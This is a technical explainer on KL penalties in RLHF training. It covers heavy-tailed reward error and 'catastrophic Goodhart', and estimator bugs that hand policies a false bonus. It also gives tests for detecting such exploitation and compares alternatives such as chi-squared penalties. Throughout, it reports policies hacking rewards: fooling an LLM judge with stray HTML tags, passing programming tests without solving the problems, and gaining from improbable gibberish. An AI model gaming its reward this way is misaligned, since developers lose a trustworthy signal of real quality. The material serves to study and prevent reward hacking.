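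The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between the first two is too small to choose between them, but statistical tests on the larger proxies favoured √(log M).

Aouad and colleagues also derive this form from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. No policy with a KL budget of K nats can then gain more than

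σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Drifting further than the data can support brings no further gain. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

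In this model, the gain levels off but doesn't have to fall, because the reward model gives every response its expected true reward given the data. No policy can over-optimise such a reward model on average, but real reward models are often confidently wrong about unfamiliar text. The experiments only selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy, without training a policy, so they don't show how PPO or GRPO would use the same budget.

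### When the error has heavy tails

So far, a small KL divergence has at least limited the damage, but whether it does depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out what such tails mean for the KL penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

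The reward can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, but a distribution in which the probability of exceeding x falls as x^(−2) is heavy-tailed.

The first theorem in "Catastrophic Goodhart" states that if the reference distribution of reward is heavy-tailed, some other distribution has both an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The proof chooses a high threshold t and raises the total probability of outcomes above it to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each of those outcomes has a reward above t, so together they add at least about c to the mean.

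Take the t^(−2) tail with c = 10 and t = 10^6. The reference probability of exceeding a million is 10^(−12), and the new distribution raises it to 10^(−5). This adds at least about 10^(−5) × 10^6 = 10 to the mean reward. The KL divergence is

10^(−5) · log(10^(−5)/10^(−12)) + (1 − 10^(−5)) · log((1 − 10^(−5))/(1 − 10^(−12))) ≈ 0.00016 − 0.00001 = 0.00015 nats

At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.000015, for a gain of 10. (The chi-squared divergence, which some researchers prefer as a penalty, would be about 100 for the same change.) A higher threshold makes the gain cheaper still, but only if the tail is heavy:

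| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with tail t^(−2) | KL with tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^(−2) | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 10^6 | 10^(−5) | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 10^9 | 10^(−8) | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

In each row, the mean rises by at least about 10. With the exponential tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats however far out the threshold is. Even the most efficient way of raising that distribution's mean by 10 requires 7.6 nats.

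The second theorem covers light tails in general. If the KL divergence is bounded, so is the mean, and as the divergence shrinks to zero the mean returns to its reference value. The third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, and each token only adds to that text, so a policy can reproduce any reweighting of complete responses. Reweighting them by reward alone adds no further KL divergence.

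Together these results give what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If utility has a light tail but the error gives the reward a heavy one, some policies have enormous average reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Because the divergence is so small, their average utility can hardly differ from the reference policy's. For such a reward, the upper bound on the penalised return, β · log Z(x), is infinite at every β, so no coefficient is large enough to prevent this.

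### Light tails and independence

The fourth theorem gives the good news. If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β falls to zero. The closed-form optimum shows why. It multiplies each response's probability by

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

When X and V are independent, the factor for X has no effect on the distribution of V, so the policy improves V as if there were no error. If both are standard normal and β = 0.5, for example, V and X each average 2 under the optimal policy, at a KL divergence of 4 nats. Half of the gain in reward is noise and the other half is real, which is regressional Goodhart and nothing worse. (The theorem needs slightly thinner tails than it states. If the error has the tail e^(−x), the objective has no maximum once β is 1 or less. Tails that fall faster than every exponential,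 as normal ones do, avoid this.)

Two more theorems replace the KL penalty with a cut-off that keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, and the pattern is the same. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed independent error returns average utility to its starting level, while sufficiently light-tailed error lets it grow without limit.

All the reassuring results assume independence, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A total of 10 could come from V = 10, which is ten standard deviations out. It is far more likely to come from V near 1 and X near 9, which is only four and a half. Selecting for ever higher reward therefore picks responses of unremarkable utility.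 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average utility as 0. It should be 1, because the selection favours the top of the interval, but their point stands.)

In the curves of Gao and colleagues, the gold score fell although reward models appear to have light tails. "Catastrophic Goodhart" explains this by dependence between a reward model's error and a response's true quality. Responses with a large error may have features that people actively dislike. The paper also mentions the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones don't.

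### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for the Llama texts both looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards for random tokens had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light tail.

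Random sampling seldom reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate highly. The best one scored 2.24, while Llama's ordinary texts averaged −0.33. But Llama gave the sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time and otherwise wrote like Llama would have a KL divergence of

0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35 nats

and would gain about 0.026 in reward. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could confine itself to the best one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses, which would raise the reward far more.

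The result depends heavily on the coefficient. At β = 0.1, the penalty for using the sequence would be 1.3, about fifty times the gain. At β = 0.001, which some recent recipes use, it would be 0.013, or half the gain. The penalty would then no longer rule out even this gibberish, although a policy would almost never produce it by chance and so could hardly learn it through ordinary RL.

The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out higher scores elsewhere. Strictly speaking, a model with a finite vocabulary and context can't have a heavy-tailed reward, since there are only finitely many texts to score. In practice, a policy can still gain from very improbable texts if they score highly enough to outweigh the KL penalty for producing them.

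Kwa and colleagues don't expect catastrophic Goodhart to be the usual outcome of RLHF. The policies in their proof are one family among many that score well, and training is more likely to increase reward and KL divergence together, so utility can also rise. A bounded reward prevents the failure entirely, and RLVR's pass-or-fail checkers give bounded rewards. They consider the failure more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β towards a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the reward is large, a policy under a cap can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by writing better responses the rest of the time. They also expect some future rewards to be naturally heavy-tailed, such as the profits of a trading agent. Capping those rewards would create a new problem, because they would no longer reflect the size of very large gains and losses.

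Later work hasn't overturned the finding of light tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This makes the tail heavier without changing the ranking of responses. With a power of 8, for example, a score of 1 stays at 1 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

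They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With the stretched scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy drifted, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. This confirms that heavy tails can make a KL penalty fail in actual training, but it doesn't show that developers encounter such tails in practice.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, measured the tails separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found that they varied widely. The paper scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and calls a tail "heavy" when many responses score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues' theorems use a different meaning of "heavy". The mean of a reward capped at 1 cannot exceed 1, so the construction with rare, enormous rewards can't apply to the tails in *Best-of-Tails*.

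## How can exploitation of the penalty be detected and stopped?

Errors in a reward model are hard to find because nobody has the true reward to compare it with. A faulty KL penalty is easier to catch, since code can compute the exact KL divergence at any token and compare it with the estimate. This section starts with the tests that take the least work, which use numbers that most runs already log.

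### Log the task reward and the penalty separately

A false bonus raises the total return, so developers can't tell from a rising total whether the policy is making real progress. This applies to `objective/rlhf_reward` in TRL's PPO trainer, which combines the task reward and the penalty and which Hugging Face tells users should keep going up. The trainer also logs the task reward as `objective/scores` and the penalty as `objective/non_score_reward`, so developers can plot each one separately.

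The first step is to check the sign of the penalty. TRL's documentation defines `objective/non_score_reward` as β times the KL and subtracts it from the score, but *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) describes it as a negative number that the code adds. Comparing the logged score, penalty and total reward shows which is right.

The penalty's contribution to the return should not stay above zero. It can legitimately rise while remaining negative, for example from −0.8 to −0.1 if the policy moves back towards the reference policy.

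### Test the average log-ratio

A negative log-ratio on one response is normal, so the test uses the average over many responses. It sums the log-ratios in each response, averages these totals, and divides the average by its standard error. With 512 responses, an average of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 3/√512 = 0.13, so the average is 4.5 standard errors below zero. Response totals are safer to use than single tokens because the tokens in a response are not independent. If the code draws several responses per prompt, averages for each prompt are safer still.

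The average can be positive even when the sampling is wrong, because real drift elsewhere can hide the bonus. The ratio π_ref/π gives a sharper test. Under correct sampling its average is at most 1. When the sampling code allows only a set A of tokens, the average at a given position becomes

E_q[π_ref/π] = π_ref(A)/π(A)

For the earlier top-k policy, the average of π_ref/π is 0.9/0.09 = 10. Code that records both K1 and K3 already has the data for this test, because K3 − K1 = π_ref/π − 1. The averages of K1 and K3 should agree, but for the top-k policy they differ by 9. Only an average ratio above 1 is informative, because even with correct code, a batch that misses the rare tokens with very large ratios will average below 1.

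### Compute the exact KL on a few responses

At each position both models give a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so code can compute the divergence there without sampling:

KL_t = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

KL_t is never negative, whichever token the sampling code drew. If the tokens came from π, each token's log-ratio minus KL_t averages zero given the preceding text. These differences are then also uncorrelated across positions, so the standard error can be calculated from every token. For the top-k policy, the average difference is −2.30 − 1.80 = −4.10.

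Storing full distributions takes a lot of memory. *Sampler Replay* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2026) gives a figure of 297 KiB per token for the logits of Qwen3-4B, or about 2.8 GiB for a 10,000-token response. Keeping only KL_t for each position avoids this, and a few dozen responses are usually enough.

The code must score tokens at the same temperature it uses to sample them. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution before the code draws a token. Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy gives them 0.725 and 0.275. At a temperature of 0.7, the policy samples the tokens 80% and 20% of the time, matching the reference probabilities. If the code scores both models at a temperature of 1, the average log-ratio is −0.015, so the policy receives a small bonus for flattening its distribution.

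Another check is to compare the log-probabilities from the two engines. vLLM can return the log-probability of each sampled token, and subtracting the training engine's value and averaging gives an estimate of KL(q‖π), the term that produces every false bonus. This works only if the returned log-probabilities come from the distribution the inference engine sampled from. According to *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread on vLLM's forum, version 0.10.2 began computing its "processed" log-probabilities after temperature, penalties and top-k or top-p filtering. For the top-k policy, values from before the filtering would show no gap instead of 2.41 nats per token.

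### Read text sampled without truncation

Hugging Face recommends reading the model's output because some faults are obvious there but hard to see in the metrics. The output must be generated with plain sampling, because policies that exploit top-k sampling or a minimum length produce normal text under those settings.

This test misses the padding bonus, which a policy can exploit with almost no change to the text. Gibberish doesn't prove that the KL penalty is the cause, because an entropy bonus can also produce it.

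### Train with no task reward

With no task reward, an exact KL penalty keeps the average return at or below zero. A control run can therefore test the penalty by setting the task reward to zero and using the same sampling, scoring and update code as the suspect run. If the average return on fresh responses is reliably above zero, the penalty is faulty. Entropy bonuses and length terms must also be off, because this limit has been proved only for the KL penalty.

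An early checkpoint from the suspect run is a better starting point for the control run than the reference policy. At the reference policy, every log-ratio is zero whatever the sampling code does, so a penalty in the reward gives the update no signal. If the checkpoint's exact KL is 5 nats and β is 0.1, the return should begin near −0.5 and rise towards zero. If it passes zero, the policy is receiving a false bonus. If it stays near −0.5 or falls, the gradient may be wrong, as it is when K1 is used in the loss.

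Several faults can escape this test:

- A correct penalty may permit harmful behaviour, but without a task reward the policy has no reason to adopt it.
- K3 in the loss passes, because with no task reward its optimum is still the reference policy.
- A false bonus may exist without the update moving towards it. K1 in the reward tends to oppose the blocked-EOS bonus, for example, and a reward model that prefers short answers may have created the original gap.

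The control run also misses errors that grow with the task reward. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a task that always gives a reward of 1. The policy should learn nothing from it. But if the tokens come from q, the average update is

E_q[R · ∇log π] = E_q[R] · E_q[∇log π] + Cov_q(R, ∇log π)

With a constant nonzero reward, the covariance is zero, but the first term is not zero when q and π differ, and it pulls the policy towards the sampler. A control run with R set to zero cannot detect this pull because it removes the term. A second control run, with a constant reward of 1, no KL penalty and no baseline, would reveal it. The baseline has to be off because subtracting the group's average would make every reward zero.

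In normal training, subtracting the group's average reward reduces this drift but doesn't eliminate it, because some half-finished responses have a higher expected reward than the group's average. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on the Countdown puzzle with slightly altered weights in the sampler. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0, and most stable when they subtracted the group's average.

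### A worked log

Here are invented numbers for a run with β = 0.1, K1 in the reward, and a minimum length of 20 tokens. KL values are totals per response.

| Step | Task reward | Estimated KL | Penalty's contribution | Total return | Exact KL | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.0 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.60 | +0.8 | −0.08 | 0.52 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 200 | 0.61 | −4.5 | +0.45 | 1.06 | 7.7 | 23 |
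| 300 | 0.60 | −20.4 | +2.04 | 2.64 | 32.2 | 21 |
| 400 | 0.61 | −46.9 | +4.69 | 5.30 | 52.6 | 21 |

After step 100, the total return rises tenfold while the task reward stays flat, so the gain comes from the penalty. The exact KL shows that the policy is moving away from the reference policy, which should increase the penalty, yet the estimated KL has become strongly negative. At step 200 the estimate is already 34 standard errors below zero, assuming 512 responses and a standard deviation of 3 nats.

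The next step is to split the log-ratio by position. Suppose that at step 400 each of the first 20 tokens averages about −2.5, and the rest of the response adds 2.7 in total. This suggests that the blocked EOS token is the cause. Top-k sampling would spread negative values over the whole response, and padding would put them after its end. The mean length also fits this explanation, since responses now stop almost as soon as EOS is unblocked. With plain sampling, this policy would end 92% of its responses at the first token.

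Restarting from step 100 is better than removing the minimum length at step 400, which would stop the bonus but leave a policy that hardly writes anything. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) recommends changing one variable per run, to make the cause of any improvement clear, and recording the library versions and KL estimator with each run. Verma also advises against stopping a run automatically on one bad signal. In this log, a negative KL estimate and a rising exact KL would together justify stopping by step 200.

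### Sample plainly and mask the rest

The simplest fix is to sample from the policy's full distribution. For PPO, Hugging Face recommends no minimum length, no top-k or top-p truncation, and random sampling instead of greedy decoding. The recommended settings do include a maximum length, which is safe because it cuts a response off without changing how the earlier tokens were sampled.

Developers who want longer answers can subtract a fixed amount from the task reward of short ones, without changing how responses are sampled. For the opposite problem, TRL's PPO trainer has a similar option that lowers the score of responses that never reach EOS.

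The penalty and the update should both exclude padding and any other tokens the code inserted. If EOS is also the padding token, the mask must identify padding by position rather than by token ID. Masking every step where EOS was blocked would also remove the false bonus, but it would leave the tokens generated at those steps unrestrained.

### Score tokens under the distribution that produced them

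If truncation is necessary, the code can rescale the probabilities over the allowed tokens before computing the log-ratio. It matters which models it does this for. The earlier top-k policy, which gives 0.06 and 0.03 to tokens with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, shows the difference:

| Models rescaled | Quantity that K1 estimates | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π) | −2.30 |
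| Reference policy only | KL(q‖q_ref) − KL(q‖π) | −2.41 |
| Trained policy only | KL(q‖π_ref) | +0.11 |
| Both | KL(q‖q_ref) | 0 |

Rescaling the trained policy removes the false bonus. Rescaling both policies gives a true KL divergence between their truncated versions. That divergence is zero here because the truncated policies write identical text, but it doesn't restrain the probability outside the top two tokens. The model is therefore safe to use only with the same truncation.

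Importance sampling, which weights each token by π/q, is not enough because it can't restore tokens that the sampling code never draws. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned off top-p truncation in their *Stale but Stable* experiments because their theory requires the sampler to give some probability to every token the policy can produce. For the top-k policy, the weights shrink the average log-ratio from −2.30 to 0.09 × (−2.30) = −0.21, which still rewards the policy. With exact weights, the average can't fall below −π_ref(A)/e, or −0.33 in this example, so the bonus is smaller but remains.

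### Reusing the sampling mask and expert routing

DeepSeek's "Keep Sampling Mask" records which tokens top-p or top-k sampling allowed at each step, then applies the same restriction to the current policy during training. Without it, the importance ratio is wrong even before the first update. If the allowed tokens at a step have a total probability of 0.9, the sampled token's ratio is 0.9 instead of 1.

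*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes masking the old and current policies but doesn't mention the reference policy. By the comparison above, masking the trained policy is enough to prevent a false bonus. DeepSeek's KL term is also a K3 estimate in the loss, so the mask there mainly stabilises the policy update.

With "Keep Routing", a method for mixture-of-experts models, the inference engine records which experts processed each token, and the training engine sends the token through the same ones. This prevents a rounding difference from switching a token to other experts, but smaller numerical differences remain.

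*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that using the sampling mask with top-p sampling kept the model's language consistent during RL, and that Keep Routing, which DeepSeek has used since DeepSeek-V3-0324, was crucial for stable training. The paper gives no measurements comparing training with and without either technique, and neither finding concerns a false bonus.

In *Stale but Stable*, a run with routing replay scored 35.83% on AIME24, compared with 34.17% for a run without it. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, that is a difference of four answers out of 240. *T1* (2026), which describes RL for an agent that works in a computer terminal, reports that recording the routing takes under 3% of generation time. Its code aborts if a routing record is missing, because silently dropping those responses could bias the batch.

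Aghajohari and colleagues treat both of DeepSeek's techniques as ways to replay the sampler's computation in the training engine. They also replay the logits, which makes the two engines' probabilities equal and so removes KL(q‖π). When they trained on school mathematics problems with a heavily compressed sampler, replaying the full logits gave a training reward of about 0.40, and replaying the model's internal activations as well raised it to 0.60. These experiments used plain sampling, so they support replay as a remedy for differences between engines but don't test the sampling mask.

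Storing the mask is safer than recomputing it. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils* documents code in the NeMo RL library that applies top-k and top-p filters to logits. If the training engine repeats the filtering on slightly different probabilities, a sampled token near the cut-off can fall outside the new set and receive a probability of zero.

### What libraries do by default in 2026

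The current defaults for GRPO avoid most of these problems. TRL's *grpo trainer* documentation lists a temperature of 1.0, no top-p truncation and β = 0, so there is no KL penalty to exploit. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* and EasyDeL's *grpo config* list the same temperature and top-p settings. TRL and Unsloth also turn on an importance-sampling correction when vLLM generates the text.

TRL's PPO trainer, now in the library's experimental section, is closer to the setup behind the early reports. It defaults to the K1 estimator, a β of 0.05 and a temperature of 0.7. Because the default temperature is not 1, it is important to score responses at the sampling temperature. The trainer has no configuration options for top-k, top-p or a minimum length.

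Published recipes can override safe defaults. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of TRL settings for reproducing papers, includes a recipe with top-p at 0.99 and top-k at 100. The recipe sets β to 0, so the truncation can't create a KL bonus there, but it could if someone copied the sampling settings into a run with the K1 estimator in the reward.

### Why clipping negative estimates is not a repair

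Replacing negative log-ratios with zero removes the bonus, but it also hides the negative values that signal exploitation. The top-k policy would show a KL of exactly zero, although its true divergence was 1.80 nats per token.

Clipping also inflates a correct penalty, because K1 averages to the true KL only when its negative values are included. In the "rained" and "snowed" example, clipping doubles the average from 0.19 to 0.38. The relative error is larger when the two policies are close. If log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.05, the true KL is about 0.00125 nats per token, while the clipped average is about 0.02, or 16 times as much.

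Clipping only the batch average does less harm to individual tokens, but it turns the penalty off whenever the average is negative. The policy can then keep drifting without a penalty, and the logged KL is again zero.

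## Does replacing or dropping the KL penalty remove the problem?

Dropping the KL penalty stops a policy from getting a false bonus from the penalty or following its incorrect gradient. It also removes what keeps the policy where the task reward is reliable, so the safety of dropping the penalty depends on that reward. Cohen and colleagues proposed keeping the KL penalty but using a pessimistic reference policy. The replacements below change what the penalty measures, which gives the policy different errors to exploit.

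### Training without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open RL system for reasoning models, briefly justifies leaving out the KL penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. Starting from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, the system scored 50 points on the AIME 2024 competition problems. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for models with very long outputs, follows DAPO in dropping the penalty.

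A policy moving far from its starting point doesn't show that the movement is harmless. A better reason for DAPO to drop the KL penalty is that it has no reward model that could become less accurate as the policy changes. Instead, a rule gives 1 for an answer equivalent to the correct one and −1 for any other. DAPO still has other regularisers, including a reward adjustment for overlong responses.

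Ackermann and colleagues show how much the outcome depends on the reward. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from either a rule that checked the answer and its format or a small language model acting as a judge, which saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Model size | Reward | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
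|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 0.5B | Judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5B | Rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 1.5B | Judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the reward came from the rule, the KL penalty limited the smaller model's improvement and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the reward came from the judge and there was no penalty, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues found that unregularised training produced excessive brackets and new HTML tags that fooled the judge.

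Checkers can have weaknesses too. Some models learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. Ackermann and colleagues argue that even a sound checker can be hacked if the policy concentrates on easy problems. In an unregularised run on MATH, accuracy on the hardest group of problems fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. But accuracy fell in four of the five groups, so the policy wasn't gaining reward on these test problems, and overfitting would explain the result at least as well as a focus on easy problems.

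A checker also can't protect abilities it doesn't test. In *APO* (2025), which applied RL to models that handle images and text, the model without a KL penalty learned reasoning tasks faster and scored higher for most of training. Its performance later declined, while the penalised model kept improving and was consistently better on general benchmarks. The penalty can also help when responses come from an older version of the policy, as in the asynchronous runs of Shah and colleagues.

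*DeepSeek-V3.2* combines rule-based and learned rewards in one RL stage. Reasoning and agent tasks use a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a generative reward model grades responses against a rubric written for each prompt. DeepSeek says that training on all these tasks together also helps prevent forgetting. It doesn't explain why the best KL strength varied by domain, but the GSM8K results suggest that rule-based rewards may need a weaker KL penalty than learned graders.

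Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as models trained on rule-based rewards without the KL penalty, and a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping it for stability. Kimi's developers seem to have dropped it by the time of Kimi K3.

### A bound based on chi-squared divergence

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a penalty that limits how much a policy can gain from a proxy's errors. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions produced by a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's.

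In one example, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but a policy trained to maximise speed stopped a car on the motorway's on-ramp indefinitely. This kept motorway traffic from having to slow for merging cars, but the cars on the ramp never arrived.

The penalty compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations (states) and actions it visits, with later steps counting for less:

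μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the term 1{…} equals one when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures is

χ² = E_π[μ_π/μ_base] − 1

Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

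G ≥ (1/r) · (G̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The proof separates out the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise a quantity's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The unexplained part can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from a gain in true reward.

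Suppose r = 0.6 and χ² = 1. The unexplained part can contribute at most 0.8 standard deviations to the proxy gain. If the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The largest possible proxy gain at this divergence is 1, so the bound guarantees a positive true gain only if the policy achieves more than 80% of that maximum. With r = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 44%.

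The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises the bound has a true reward at least as high as the base policy's, but not necessarily higher. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem where some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The right penalty strength also depends on r, which developers can't calculate without the true reward.

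### Why chi-squared punishes large ratios more

If the reference policy shows a behaviour with probability p, a policy that always shows it must have a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from the reference, as before, and a χ² divergence of at least 1/p − 1.

| p | KL | χ² | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 99 | 9.95 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 9,999 | 100 |

Going from one response in 100 to one in 10,000 doubles the KL divergence but multiplies √χ², the quantity in the penalty, by ten.

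A chi-squared penalty gives much less protection against bad behaviour that is already common. A policy can go from making a false claim in half its responses to making one in every response at a √χ² of only 1.

### What the experiments compared

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in the traffic simulator, in RLHF and in three other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the policy set lockdown levels and the proxy left out some political downsides. In a diabetes simulator, the policy chose insulin doses and the proxy gave priority to the cost of insulin. In a small gridworld, a robot could water tomatoes or stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.

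The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the four environments without a language model. Higher values are better, and each penalty uses its best coefficient.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
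| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

In the glucose environment, nearly all the improvement came from measuring occupancy rather than from choosing χ² over KL. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the gridworld. KL did better than χ² in the pandemic simulator when the penalty covered visited states but not actions (−10.24 against −10.68).

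In ordinary RLHF, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the usual KL penalty summed over tokens, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once models use tools or hold long conversations, but that depends on how developers define the state. If the state includes the full transcript, the probabilities of the tool outputs are the same under both policies, so they cancel and the two measures stay equal. The measures can differ if the state is something many transcripts could produce, such as the contents of a database.

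The RLHF test used a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The score was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. The difference is small, but the χ² penalty was more reliable. Policies trained with it beat the base policy at five of nine coefficients, compared with two for KL. Across five seeds, the χ² win rate against the base policy stayed between 52% and 54%, while one KL run fell to 12%.

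However, the baseline was not a KL penalty with the correct gradient. With ρ = π/π_ref, the two loss terms were

χ² runs: ρ + 1/ρ − 2

KL runs: log ρ + 1/ρ − 1

The second is K3 in the loss, which follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). Under exact sampling, the first gives that same gradient plus half the gradient of χ². The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a χ² term to a reversed KL penalty. K3 in the loss did worse than correct gradients in the tests by Shah and colleagues, so a better baseline might have narrowed the gap.

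Neither loss term can be negative. For the top-k policy described earlier, where ρ is 0.1 for every sampled token, the χ² term is 8.1, so the policy gets no false bonus.

### When the penalty comes from a discriminator

In the environments without a language model, no formula gives the occupancy ratio, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a second network, the discriminator. In each round, they collected equal numbers of runs from the current policy and the base policy, then trained the discriminator to tell them apart. Its output d̂ estimates log(μ_π/μ_base). The discriminator was small, with two layers of 256 units, but the method requires fresh base-policy runs every round.

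The χ² penalty uses the exponential of d̂, so if d̂ is too low by 2, the estimated ratio is too low by a factor of 7.4. Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty because it sometimes grew so large that training could not finish. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results.

A policy could exploit the discriminator by finding states where d̂ is too low. In the KL version, the code adds −λ · d̂ to the reward (λ is the penalty strength), so a strongly negative error gives a false bonus, just as K1 can. In the χ² version, the bonus is capped at λ/√χ² because an exponential is never negative, though underestimating χ² raises the cap. A policy that has reached the cap can also move further away without a larger penalty.

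Retraining the discriminator every round should correct many of these errors. In the glucose environment, the discriminator's output closely matched the exact log-ratio. That check used an ordinary trained policy, so it doesn't show how accurate the discriminator would be on a policy that had learned to exploit its errors.

### Gradient regularisation and reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues' approach doesn't require the policy to stay close to the reference. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward model, where a small change in a response causes a large change in its score. If true quality changes smoothly, the reward model must be wrong about such pairs. Suppose a tenth of the pairs that a policy produces are close enough that their true rewards differ by at most 0.5, but their scores differ by more than 2. The reward model's average loss on comparisons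 must then be at least 0.013 above the minimum.

To steer training away from sharp peaks, Ackermann and colleagues penalise the squared size of the reward gradient:

E[r] − c · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected reward and c sets the strength. A small gradient tends to go with a flat optimum, where slightly different weights earn almost the same reward. The code estimates the penalty's gradient by moving the weights a small step, computing the reward gradient again, and comparing the two. Reusing the same responses keeps this cheap. In one setup, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

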